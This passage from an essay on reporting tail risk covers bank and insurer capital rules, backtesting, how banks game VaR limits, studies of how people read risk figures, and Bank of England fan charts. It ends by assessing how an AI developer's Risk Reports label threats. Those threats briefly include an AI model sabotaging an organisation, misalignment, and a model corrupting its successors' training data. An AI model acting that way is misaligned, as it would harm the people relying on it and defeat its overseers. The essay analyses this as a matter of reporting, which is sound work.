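| Pareto, tail index 2, minimum 1 | 10 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Hazard A, yearly deaths | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Hazard B, yearly deaths | 0 | 80 | 0 | 200 |

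A bank with normally distributed losses would need almost the same capital after the switch, while one with the Pareto tail would need about 26% more. The new figure would reflect Hazard B, which the old one left out, but would not distinguish Hazard B from Hazard A.

Banks do not simply report a 97.5% ES. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* makes them adjust it in three ways. One allows for the time it takes to sell an asset or hedge its risk. The horizon is 10 days for the price of a large company's shares, but 60 days for the extra interest that investors demand on risky corporate debt. Banks calculate every ES over ten days and then combine them:

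ES = √[ES₁² + Σ ESⱼ² × (Hⱼ − Hⱼ₋₁)/10], with j running from 2 to 5.

The horizons H₁ to H₅ are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days. ES₁ covers the whole portfolio, and ESⱼ covers only the risks with a horizon of at least Hⱼ. Suppose the ten-day ES is $10 million for the whole portfolio and $6 million for its 60-day risks alone. The result is the square root of 10² + 6² × (1 + 2 + 2), or about $16.7 million. This method applies the square-root-of-time rule in steps, so it can still understate the danger of rare crashes over longer periods.

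The bank also adjusts the figure to reflect a crisis. It finds the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, in data going back at least to 2007, and calculates ES as if those conditions had returned. Many newer instruments have no prices from that time, so the bank may use a smaller set of market variables and scale up the result. If the smaller set gives an ES of $30 million in the crisis and $10 million today, and the full set gives $12 million today, the stressed ES is $30 million × 12/10, or $36 million.

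The remaining adjustment limits how much diversification can reduce the capital requirement. The bank calculates ES for the whole portfolio, then separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. Its capital depends on the average of the overall figure and the sum of the five separate ones, so it gets only half of the diversification benefit in its own model. For risks with too little price data to model, the bank uses a stress scenario. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank has to assume the maximum possible loss.

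The capital figure is poorly suited to backtesting because it describes a hypothetical crisis and mixes several horizons, so no day's loss is directly comparable with it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, adds that big banks change their portfolios considerably over several days. A loss over 60 days would partly reflect trades that the bank made after calculating its risk.

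Supervisors therefore test the model on a different figure, the one-day 99% VaR. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares this figure with its results over the last 250 trading days. It counts the days when its loss exceeded the VaR, first using its actual results and then using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. If there are up to four such days, the bank multiplies its modelled capital figure by 1.5. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at five days and 2 at ten, when the supervisor may also ban the model.

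Each trading desk faces its own test, and loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceedances of its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% VaR. A correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 a year. The limits are generous enough that a desk exceeding its 99% VaR four times as often as it should has about an 80% chance of passing at that level. The desk must also show that its model's daily profits and losses resemble those from the bank's pricing systems. This comparison can reveal risks the model leaves out.

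A bank can pass these tests with a model that badly underestimates losses beyond the 99% level, even though its capital depends on those losses. Kratz and colleagues point out that the Committee also wants banks to consider more advanced backtests, including ones based on ES, but the automatic penalties depend on VaR.

The United States has not yet adopted ES. The FDIC's *Stressed VaR-based measure* shows that American rules still used VaR and a stressed VaR in June 2026. In March the FDIC and the other two federal bank regulators had proposed moving to ES, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules.

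### Insurers

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, uses a one-year 99.5% VaR, which its preamble describes as allowing ruin in no more than one case in 200. The EU amended the law in 2025, with most changes due to apply from January 2027, but kept this level. Switzerland uses a one-year 99% ES.

The two standards are close for normally distributed losses (2.58 and 2.67 standard deviations) but can differ greatly for a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer's only risk is a 0.45% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim. Ignoring the other minimum requirements in both systems, the insurer would need no capital for this risk under the European standard, because its 99.5% VaR is zero, but would need $450 million under the Swiss standard, because that is its 99% ES.

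AM Best, an American agency that rates insurers, uses four confidence levels. In the method it introduced in 2017, it estimates the capital an insurer needs at the 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.6% levels and calculates a ratio for each:

BCAR = (available capital − required capital) / available capital × 100.

BCAR stands for Best's Capital Adequacy Ratio. AM Best calculates it at four confidence levels, and a ratio above zero means that the insurer has enough capital at that level. AM Best then turns the four ratios into one of six grades.

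| Ratios | Grade |
|---|---|
| Above 25 at 99.6% | Strongest |
| Above 10 and up to 25 at 99.6% | Very strong |
| Above 0 at 99.5%, but no more than 10 at 99.6% | Strong |
| Above 0 at 99%, but not at 99.5% | Adequate |
| Above 0 at 95%, but not at 99% | Weak |
| 0 or below at 95% | Very weak |

If the insurer with the $1 billion risk has $900 million of capital, its ratio is 100 at the 99.5% level and −11 at the 99.6% level. By these ratios alone it would be "strong", although the claim would bankrupt it. Someone who saw all four ratios would notice the sudden drop, but the grade conceals it. The grade mostly records how far into the tail the insurer's capital lasts, and it doesn't depend on the size of losses rarer than one in 250 years. (AM Best also considers other evidence before deciding on a rating.)

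### Nuclear waste

Since 1985 the United States has set two probability limits on releases from nuclear waste repositories. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 191*, the total release over 10,000 years must have less than a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding a set quantity, Q, and less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 10Q. This means the 90% quantile of releases must be at most Q and the 99.9% quantile at most 10Q.

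On logarithmic scales, a line through these two limits has a slope of −2, like the Dutch limit line for industrial sites, but only the two points are binding here. A release of 9Q could have almost the same probability as one just above Q, and the limits don't require a release of 1,000Q to be rarer than one of 11Q.

The rule remains in force and covers the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons production. EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* notes that the rule does not cover Yucca Mountain, which has its own standard.

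The department must submit more than the two quantiles when it applies for approval. EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006) requires it to calculate many exceedance curves, each with different values for uncertain quantities, and display the full range. There must be enough curves to give a 95% chance that the highest one, at releases of Q and 10Q, lies above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. The probability that n random curves all miss the top 1% is 0.99ⁿ, so the department needs at least 299 curves. FindLaw's *Results of performance assessments* confirms that these requirements were unchanged in January 2025.

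The mean of the curves must meet both limits with 95% statistical confidence. The 95% accounts only for the sampling error in estimating the mean from a few hundred random curves, so it is not the department's confidence that the repository will meet the limits. Calculating more curves would reduce the sampling error without improving anyone's knowledge of the rock.

The mean can also meet the limit when some curves far exceed it. Suppose 95% of curves give a 1% chance of exceeding Q, and the other 5% give a 100% chance. The mean probability is 5.95%, below the limit of 10%, even though there is a 1-in-20 chance that the repository is bound to exceed Q. Displaying every curve lets the EPA see which ones exceed the limit and ask what they have in common.

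EPA guidance, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, allows the department to leave out of its analysis any category of event with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Ten categories just below that threshold could have a combined probability of almost 1 in 1,000, which is the limit the rule sets for releases above 10Q. The list of triplets is then deliberately incomplete, although the omission is public.

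### A probability for every day

The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, requires a bank under *Section 3.205* to keep three figures for each part of its trading portfolio on each of the last 500 business days: the 99% VaR, the actual profit or loss, and the probability that its model had given to a worse result. The rule calls this probability a p-value, and the bank must make it available within 60 days. Supervisors can use the p-values to test the model's whole loss distribution without seeing it.

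Suppose a bank's model says that tomorrow's losses are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. If the bank then loses $25 million, the p-value is 0.6%, because the model gave a 0.6% chance of a larger loss. If it gains $5 million, the p-value is 69%.

If the model is right, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A p-value is below 1% exactly when the loss exceeds the 99% quantile, which happens on 1% of days. The same argument works for any other level t:

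P(p ≤ t) = P(L ≥ VaR(1 − t)) = t, for continuous losses.

A supervisor with 500 p-values should therefore find about five below 1%, about 12 or 13 below 2.5%, and about 50 between 40% and 50%. If the true standard deviation is $15 million instead of $10 million, about 30 will be below 1%. The supervisor can choose which quantiles to check after seeing the results, so a bank cannot prepare for a test at one known level. The p-values should also be independent from day to day, so a run of low ones suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

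The bank's distribution changes every day as it trades and markets move. The p-values put these distributions on the same scale, so a supervisor can test them together without learning how the bank priced each position. The three figures also give two points on each day's exceedance curve. In the example, the chance of losing more than $23.3 million was 1%, and the chance of losing more than $25 million was 0.6%.

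The standard American backtest, set out in the Federal Reserve's *§ 217.205* (2014), compares 250 days of trading losses with the one-day 99% VaR and records only whether each loss exceeded it. A loss barely above the VaR therefore counts the same as one ten times larger, even though their p-values are very different.

Evenly spread p-values don't prove that a model is good, since a crude forecaster who always uses the long-run distribution can produce them too. P-values also need an adjustment when losses are usually zero. In a quiet year, Hazard B has a 0.02% chance of a larger loss, so without the adjustment the quiet year would seem extreme. Analysts can instead draw the p-value at random, between 0.02% and 100% for a quiet year and between 0 and 0.02% for a disaster. The p-values will then be evenly spread if the model is right, but after 50 quiet years they will contain almost no evidence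 about the disaster.

Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026) warn in *Systemic Risk Surveillance* that a supervisor who repeats an ordinary backtest every day will almost certainly reject a correct model eventually. They set a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any such false alarm over the whole monitoring period below a chosen level. In turbulent periods, their method rejected a model of large American banks with constant correlations, but not one with changing correlations.

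### Shifting losses beyond the quantile

A bank can respond to a rule by changing its portfolio, which changes its loss distribution. Guégan and Tarrant describe how this happened after the first Basel agreement in 1988. Banks had to hold the same capital for every corporate loan, whatever its quality, so they bought more of the risky debt, which paid higher interest, and less of the safe debt.

A VaR limit creates a similar opportunity. Suppose a bank with no other risks sells a contract that has a 0.9% chance each year of costing it $200 million. Ignoring the fee, its 99% VaR is zero. If it sells a second contract on the same event, it could lose $400 million, but its VaR is still zero. A second contract on an independent event would raise its VaR to $200 million, so the limit gives the bank a reason to concentrate its risk on one event.

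A bank with other risks cannot hide the contract as easily. If its yearly losses are normal with a standard deviation of $10 million, an independent contract raises its VaR from $23.3 million to $30.9 million, because years with a payout make up most of the worst 1%. The increase is still small compared with the possible loss of $200 million. If the contract pays out only in years when the bank already loses more than its VaR, which is nearly true of insurance against a market crash, the VaR does not change.

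In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), Jón Daníelsson showed that a bank can use options to lower its VaR to whatever figure it chooses. Suppose a bank has a 1.5% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $200 million. It buys protection that pays $40 million in either case, at a fair price of $0.8 million. It covers that cost by selling someone else a promise to pay $160 million in the worse case, which is also worth $0.8 million.

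| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with probability 1.5% | $100 million | $60 million |
| Loss with probability 0.5% | $200 million | $320 million |
| Expected loss | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 99% VaR | $100 million | $60 million |
| 99% ES | $150 million | $190 million |

The bank's VaR has fallen by 40%, while its worst loss has risen by 60%.

Daníelsson also argued that risk models fail once regulators rely on them, even if no bank tries to cheat. Analysts estimate the models using data from periods when banks behaved differently from one another. If a fall in prices raises every bank's VaR at once, they may all have to sell the same assets to stay within their limits. Prices then fall further than the old data would suggest.

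Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001 that an honest investor can also end up with larger losses because of a VaR limit. They studied investors who maximise their expected utility, a measure of how much they value their wealth. A small example shows the mechanism. An investor has $100 million and faces three possible states of the economy. In each state, a dollar has a price today, and it is most expensive relative to its probability in a crash, when everybody wants money. (The investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth.)

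| State | Probability | Price of $1 in that state | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a VaR limit | Wealth with a loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 80% | $0.64 | $125 million | $110 million | $108 million |
| Recession | 19.2% | $0.32 | $60 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Crash | 0.8% | $0.04 | $20 million | $17.6 million | $50 million |

A regulator now requires the 99% VaR to be at most $10 million. To comply, the investor has to hold at least $90 million in a recession but can ignore the crash, because its probability is below 1%. Paying for the extra recession protection leaves less money for the other two states, so the crash loss grows from $80 million to $82.4 million. Basak and Shapiro found that investors under such limits also make the stock market more volatile when it is falling.

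They proposed limiting the expected loss instead, with each loss weighted by the price of money in that state. In the last column of the table, the weighted shortfall below $90 million is limited to $1.6 million, which leaves the investor with $50 million after a crash.

### Does another figure help?

A limit on the 99.9% VaR would capture the loss on the $200 million contract, but a bank could replace it with a contract that loses $2 billion with 0.09% probability. The expected loss is the same, and both quantiles are zero. If the regulator adds a 99.99% quantile, the bank can again make the loss ten times larger and ten times rarer.

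| Contract | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million with probability 0.9% | 0 | $200 million | $180 million |
| $2 billion with probability 0.09% | 0 | 0 | $180 million |
| $20 billion with probability 0.009% | 0 | 0 | $180 million |

A bank cannot hide any of these contracts from an ES limit, which is a considerable improvement. Using ES would also have stopped the options trade in Daníelsson's example from lowering the bank's reported risk. But the three contracts have the same ES, and the bank's owners may prefer the one with the largest loss.

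Suppose the bank has $1 billion of capital and receives a fee of $2 million a year for whichever contract it sells. The owners cannot lose more than the $1 billion. Their expected loss is $1.8 million on the first contract, $0.9 million on the second and $0.09 million on the third, so their expected profit rises from $0.2 million on the first to about $1.9 million on the third. A careful customer would not pay the full fee for a promise the bank could not keep, but a customer who expects the government to rescue the bank might.

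An ES limit also works less well than the limit Basak and Shapiro proposed, because it gives every dollar of loss in the tail the same weight. Protection against the worst losses usually costs the most for a given probability, so the cheapest way to meet an ES limit is to insure against the milder losses in the tail and leave the worst ones uncovered.

The greater difficulty is that ES depends on the probability the bank assigns to the disaster. If the bank's model gives the $2 billion loss a probability of 0.009% instead of 0.09%, its 99% ES falls from $180 million to $18 million. Fifty years of data would probably not contradict the model, because a loss with a true annual probability of 0.09% has a 96% chance of not occurring in that time. A bank that can no longer reduce its capital requirement by changing its portfolio may therefore try to do so by changing its model.

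A similar case occurred at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, when the office investing the bank's spare deposits adopted a new model that halved its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report. The office's bets on corporate credit then lost about $6 billion that year.

Checking several levels makes this kind of error harder to hide, but each level needs its own check. Dimitriadis and Hoga illustrate this with a quantile of a bank's losses on days when the whole market does badly. If both quantiles are set at 95%, market and bank losses should both exceed them on 0.25% of days (5% of 5%). A forecaster who wrongly uses a 97.5% quantile for the market and a 90% quantile for the bank gets the same 0.25%. A supervisor who counts only the joint exceedances would miss both errors, but one who also counts the market's exceedances would find half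 as many as expected.

### What an extra figure costs

For most regulators, the obvious advantage of one binding number is that they can enforce it. Guégan and Tarrant quote the economist René Stulz: "Regulators like Value at Risk because they can regulate it." Under the Basel rules, for example, a bank with ten exceedances gets a multiplier a third higher than a bank with four, without any negotiation.

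A fixed confidence level and horizon also make banks look more comparable than they are. Two banks with identical portfolios can report different 97.5% ES figures because they use different models. The American proposal of March 2026 would address this by making a standard formula the default. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a bank could use its own model only with the supervisor's approval and only for desks where the model is sufficiently robust. Britain's bank regulator, the PRA, also plans to grant permission desk by desk.

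A standard formula makes banks easier to compare but fits each one less well. *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, welcomes the proposal but objects that parts of it still do not match economic risk closely enough. ISDA's members would benefit from lower requirements, but this is a reasonable objection to any formula that treats different portfolios alike.

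Reporting more figures also takes more work. Calculating every ES in the Basel capital formula separately could require up to 63 calculations a day, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lets banks update the diversification adjustment weekly. A large bank can handle this work because it needs the model anyway to manage its trading, but the work would be harder to justify for a small insurer.

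Some figures could reveal a company's positions to competitors, which is a good reason to report them only to supervisors. The p-value rule does this with little extra work, since a bank that already runs a daily risk model needs only one more number per day for each part of its portfolio. But outsiders then have to trust the supervisor to look at the numbers and act on them. The open questions that Touzet and colleagues list for advanced AI include who should do the modelling, who should audit it and how to share the results.

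Extra decimal places can also suggest more precision than the data support. AM Best's two highest levels, 99.5% and 99.6%, correspond to losses that insurers would expect to exceed once in 200 years and once in 250 years. At the higher level, insurers would expect only ten exceedances in 2,500 years of data. The difference between the levels can still help grade insurers consistently, as long as readers don't treat it as a measured difference in the chance of ruin.

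In its nuclear waste rule, the EPA accepts that proof "in the ordinary sense of the word" is impossible over 10,000 years and requires only a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits. The rule also includes requirements that do not depend on the calculated probabilities. A repository must have both engineered and natural barriers, so one still helps if the analyst's estimate for the other was wrong. The analysis cannot count on guards or maintenance for more than 100 years after disposal. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of probability estimates and fixed safety requirements in all five industries they examined, from aviation to finance.

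## How readers understand risk figures

A bank supervisor who receives 500 p-values knows how to test them, but many risk figures also reach people with no training in statistics, who may misread a correct number or ignore it. Most experiments on how readers understand risk figures have used students or members of the public, so it is less certain that their results apply to supervisors.

### Rare losses and longer horizons

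Many planners would worry more about Hazard B than Hazard A, although the two have the same expected loss. Ordinary people facing a similar choice did the opposite in an experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. Participants managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

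| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Only a third of players insured against the largest loss, even though it would have meant losing the farm. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people can worry about only so many things and ignore whatever seems almost impossible. They also think people treat insurance as an investment and like a good chance of getting something back. A reader who sees a tiny yearly probability may therefore disregard the loss printed beside it, however large.

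The same risk looks larger when it is stated over a longer horizon. Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, and Slovic and colleagues thought this was because each trip is so safe. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury is about 33%. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, and gave half the figures for a single trip and the rest the figures for a lifetime.

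Among those who saw the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts and 54% favoured a law requiring belts or air bags. Among those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear belts more and 78% favoured the law. However, the single-trip group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the numbers, and it measured expected rather than actual seat belt use.

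Later studies also found that the time horizon affects how people respond to a risk. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two studies that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over a longer period, such as 30 years, than in one stated for a single year. In 2020, Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther reported six experiments in which people made insurance decisions with real money at stake. People bought more insurance when they were shown the probability of a loss over a longer period, and the effect did not fade as they gained experience over repeated rounds.

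The phrase "100-year flood" is misleading. In a 2018 experiment, Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people given such a return period tended to think a flood was more likely if the last one was long ago, as if the next were due.

Both horizons give correct figures, so whoever chooses between them can influence the reader. It seems fairer to choose the horizon that matches the decision. Wearing a seat belt is a lifelong habit, so the lifetime figure suits it better than the single-trip one. Reporting both leaves less room for manipulation. When Slovic and colleagues later showed all participants both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. Supervisors can convert one horizon into another, so the choice should affect them less, though these experiments did not test professionals.

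### What "unlikely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. It uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%, "very unlikely" for those below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for those below 1%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities such words conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people overestimated the chance of the unlikely events. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

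A supervisor who knows the definitions can avoid this mistake but still can't recover the detail the words leave out. On the IPCC's scale, Hazard A is "very unlikely" to strike in a given year. Hazard B is "exceptionally unlikely", and so is a hazard a thousand times rarer than B. Verbal labels for AI risk, such as those Anthropic uses, can have the same problem.

### Ranges and pictures

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Adding a numerical range to a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust only slightly. Most of the loss of trust came from expressing the uncertainty in words. The ranges described uncertainty about the estimate, like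 the hydrologists' 90% range for a river level, and not the spread of possible future losses.

People can make better decisions from a picture of the whole distribution than from a range. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues, people decided when to leave for a bus that might come early or late. Those who saw only a predicted arrival time earned about 92% of the best possible expected payoff, while those who also saw 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance, earned about 97%. A cumulative curve, which is an exceedance curve turned upside down, worked nearly as well. Both led to better decisions than a written statement of the uncertainty, because the usefulness of a statement depended on which probability it gave.

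Dot displays that work for buses may not suit catastrophes, which can be too unlikely to show up in them. With 50 dots, Hazard A's 2% would get one dot and Hazard B would get none. Hazard B would need a display of 5,000 dots to get one, and a reader could easily miss it.

Economists have recently run a similar test with forecasts of inflation. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, compared six formats, using 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, who included economics PhD students, financial journalists, traders and central bank staff. (Naylor works at the Bank of England, which published the study.) The formats were:

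- a point forecast, which is a single line;
- a fan chart, which surrounds the line with shaded bands that should contain 70% and 90% of outcomes;
- a range, with dotted lines around 99% of outcomes;
- a box-and-whisker plot, with a box for 50% of outcomes and whiskers for 99%;
- a dot plot of nine forecasters' central predictions;
- a "speedometer", a dial with a probability printed on each section.

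The table gives the public's results.

| Format | Ease of understanding (1 to 7) | Found the most likely value | Gave the right probability for a range of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 0.2% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 0.5% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

The scores near zero in the last column mean little, because a point forecast and a dot plot contain no probabilities to read. It is more worrying that over three-quarters of the public gave a probability for these formats anyway, while nearly all the experts realised this was impossible. Half the public also thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. The range's score of 17% may be too low, since McMahon and colleagues accepted only one answer as correct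 and conceded that another was understandable.

McMahon and colleagues consider the fan chart the best format overall. Readers were slightly more accurate with the speedometer when scores for the central forecast and the uncertainty were combined, but both experts and the public found it the hardest format to understand. About 80% of the experts read the probability correctly from the fan chart, compared with 50% of the public.

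### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England made fan charts famous. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, dates the first ones to 1992, and the economist David Aikman dates their current form to February 1996. The Bank wanted to teach the public that forecasts are uncertain, especially further ahead, and to show whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the central forecast.

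A fan chart is a quantile-by-horizon table drawn as a picture. Time runs along the bottom, and the edges of the bands are quantiles. The outermost band covers 90% of outcomes, so its upper edge is the 95% quantile. Fan charts are useful for inflation but would be of little use for rare disasters. For example, a fan chart of total deaths from Hazard B would show a flat line at zero for more than 250 years.

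Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request after the inflation of the early 2020s. The review recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, mainly because of how the Bank made them. Staff based the bands on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen them or stretch them to one side. Bernanke found little or no data or analysis behind these adjustments and concluded that they gave "a false sense of precision". The Bank also did not adjust the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment together in any systematic way, although a change in one should affect the others.

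Bernanke also thought the charts communicated poorly to the public. The media rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and financial market participants interviewed for the review saw little value in them. He suggested replacing them with a section on risk that included a record of past forecast errors, alternative scenarios and a description in words.

Economists who follow the Bank responded in a collection of essays, *The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell. Richard Barwell argued that interest rates should depend on the average of all possible outcomes, not only the most likely one. If inflation has an 80% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 6%, the most likely figure is 2% but the average is 2.8%. Readers who see only the two scenarios, without their probabilities, can't calculate that average. Barwell wanted the Bank to put more work into the charts.

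Aikman pointed out that outsiders can check over many years whether outcomes fall within the bands as often as they should, and that it is unclear how anyone could check scenarios this way. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, thought choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possibilities was even more arbitrary than drawing the charts. He also blamed the public and the media for ignoring the charts, because people look to the Bank for certainty.

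Kate Barker, another former member, mostly agreed with Bernanke. In Barker's experience, people in financial markets understood the central path and the tilt of the chart well, but it was less clear that they learned much from changes in its width. Less informed readers could take a very wide fan to mean that the Bank had no idea. Barker also recalled that it never seemed appropriate for the committee to say it had become less uncertain.

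Bernanke's criticism of the adjustments is convincing, but it justifies calculating the bands better, not abandoning quantiles. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, a set of slides from December 2025, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues judged the inflation bands relatively well calibrated and the growth bands less so. Quantile regressions, the method behind growth-at-risk, did better in some respects, especially in the tails. The evidence about the public is weaker than it looks, because interviews with journalists and traders can show that people ignore a chart but not whether they would understand it.

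### After the review

The Bank said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, as MNI reported in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. But Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that it would keep the charts "for now" and base them only on past forecast errors. The MPC would describe in words whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the forecast. This removes the adjustments that Bernanke criticised most, but it also puts the committee's own judgement of the risks into words, which Budescu's readers interpreted so differently.

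In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, a speech by a current MPC member, defended the fan chart for admitting uncertainty and blamed its poor reputation mainly on the forecasts and adjustments that went into it. Taylor warned that scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution. (Taylor also thought the old charts needed a separate tool for discussing extreme events.)

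The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November brought back a central projection, alongside two scenarios. In one, energy prices rise sharply again and stay high. In the other, demand weakens enough to stop higher energy costs from spreading into wages and other prices. The overview explains both clearly, but in Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it gives readers the scenario and its consequences without the probability. Readers do learn why inflation might differ from the projection, which a fan chart can't show because, as Barker noted, it combines every source of uncertainty.

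A central bank also has to consider what happens when its forecast turns out wrong. In a laboratory experiment, Rholes and Petersen (2020) found that adding a probability distribution to a point forecast increased participants' forecast errors and reduced the central bank's credibility. McMahon and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,600 members of the British public to test whether this disadvantage lasts. Participants predicted inflation in an imaginary economy, then saw either the central bank's point forecast or its fan chart and could revise their predictions. They next learned the actual inflation rate, which the researchers had randomly set to differ from the forecast by a little or a lot, and finally saw an updated forecast.

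At first, people who saw the point forecast stayed slightly closer to the central bank's view. After the central bank's forecast missed, participants' predictions moved away from it, especially when inflation was further from its target. The fan chart substantially reduced this loss of confidence. It also made people more realistic about uncertainty, which they otherwise underestimated. A chart covering 90% of outcomes did this better than one covering 70%.

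The fan charts in this experiment were correct by design, since their 90% bands contained 90% of the outcomes that the researchers' model produced. A real central bank can't guarantee that, and bands that are too narrow could make a miss more embarrassing. The benefit after a miss was also shown only for the public, because the 75 experts took part only in the comparison of formats. A supervisor who already expects forecasts to miss learns less from the width of a fan, but needs the quantiles to check whether misses happen too often.

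## How AI developers report catastrophic risk

AI developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words, so a supervisor has no quantiles to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition rates the overall risk from misalignment, in which AI models act against their developers' intentions, as "low".

### Four threats and their labels

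Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first in the series, rated four threats.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and progress becomes dangerously fast | Very low |
| Someone uses AI to obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Someone uses AI to create a new type of weapon, potentially far worse than COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

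The summary gives no probability or time horizon for any of these ratings. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no minimum number of deaths. A reader can't place "very low" on an exceedance curve because both the loss and its probability are missing. It is also unclear whether "very low but not negligible" is a higher level than "very low" or the same level with a caveat.

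Anthropic (2026) says on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing these risks, that its Risk Reports "quantify risk". According to a footnote in the February report, Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. This is a relative increase, so such sabotage would add at least 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and at least 5 points to a 10% chance.

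Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. The marginal risk is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' models. The absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly, and a single label for both hides the difference. For example, if a terrorist could get the same help from another company's model, the marginal risk from Anthropic's model is close to zero, however dangerous that help is.

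The time horizon is also hard to pin down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz points out that the misalignment rating covers only present models, and would like Anthropic to assess future ones too. But a present model may cause harm much later, for example by corrupting the training data of its successors. So a report needs to state both the period in which people use the model and the period in which losses count. Small risks also add up over successive reports. If ten half-yearly reports each correctly put the risk at 0.5%, and the periods were independent, the risk over the five years would be almost 5%.

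Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus warned investors of a risk to humanity as a whole, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology 'could pose catastrophic or existential risk'* (2026). The warning differs from a rating of "low" but is compatible with it, because anything with a probability above zero "could" happen. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the prospectus identifies a hazard without estimating the risk.

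### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk barely changed for most of a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026, Anthropic was calling it very low but higher than for previous models. The risk had risen, but the rating could not show by how much.

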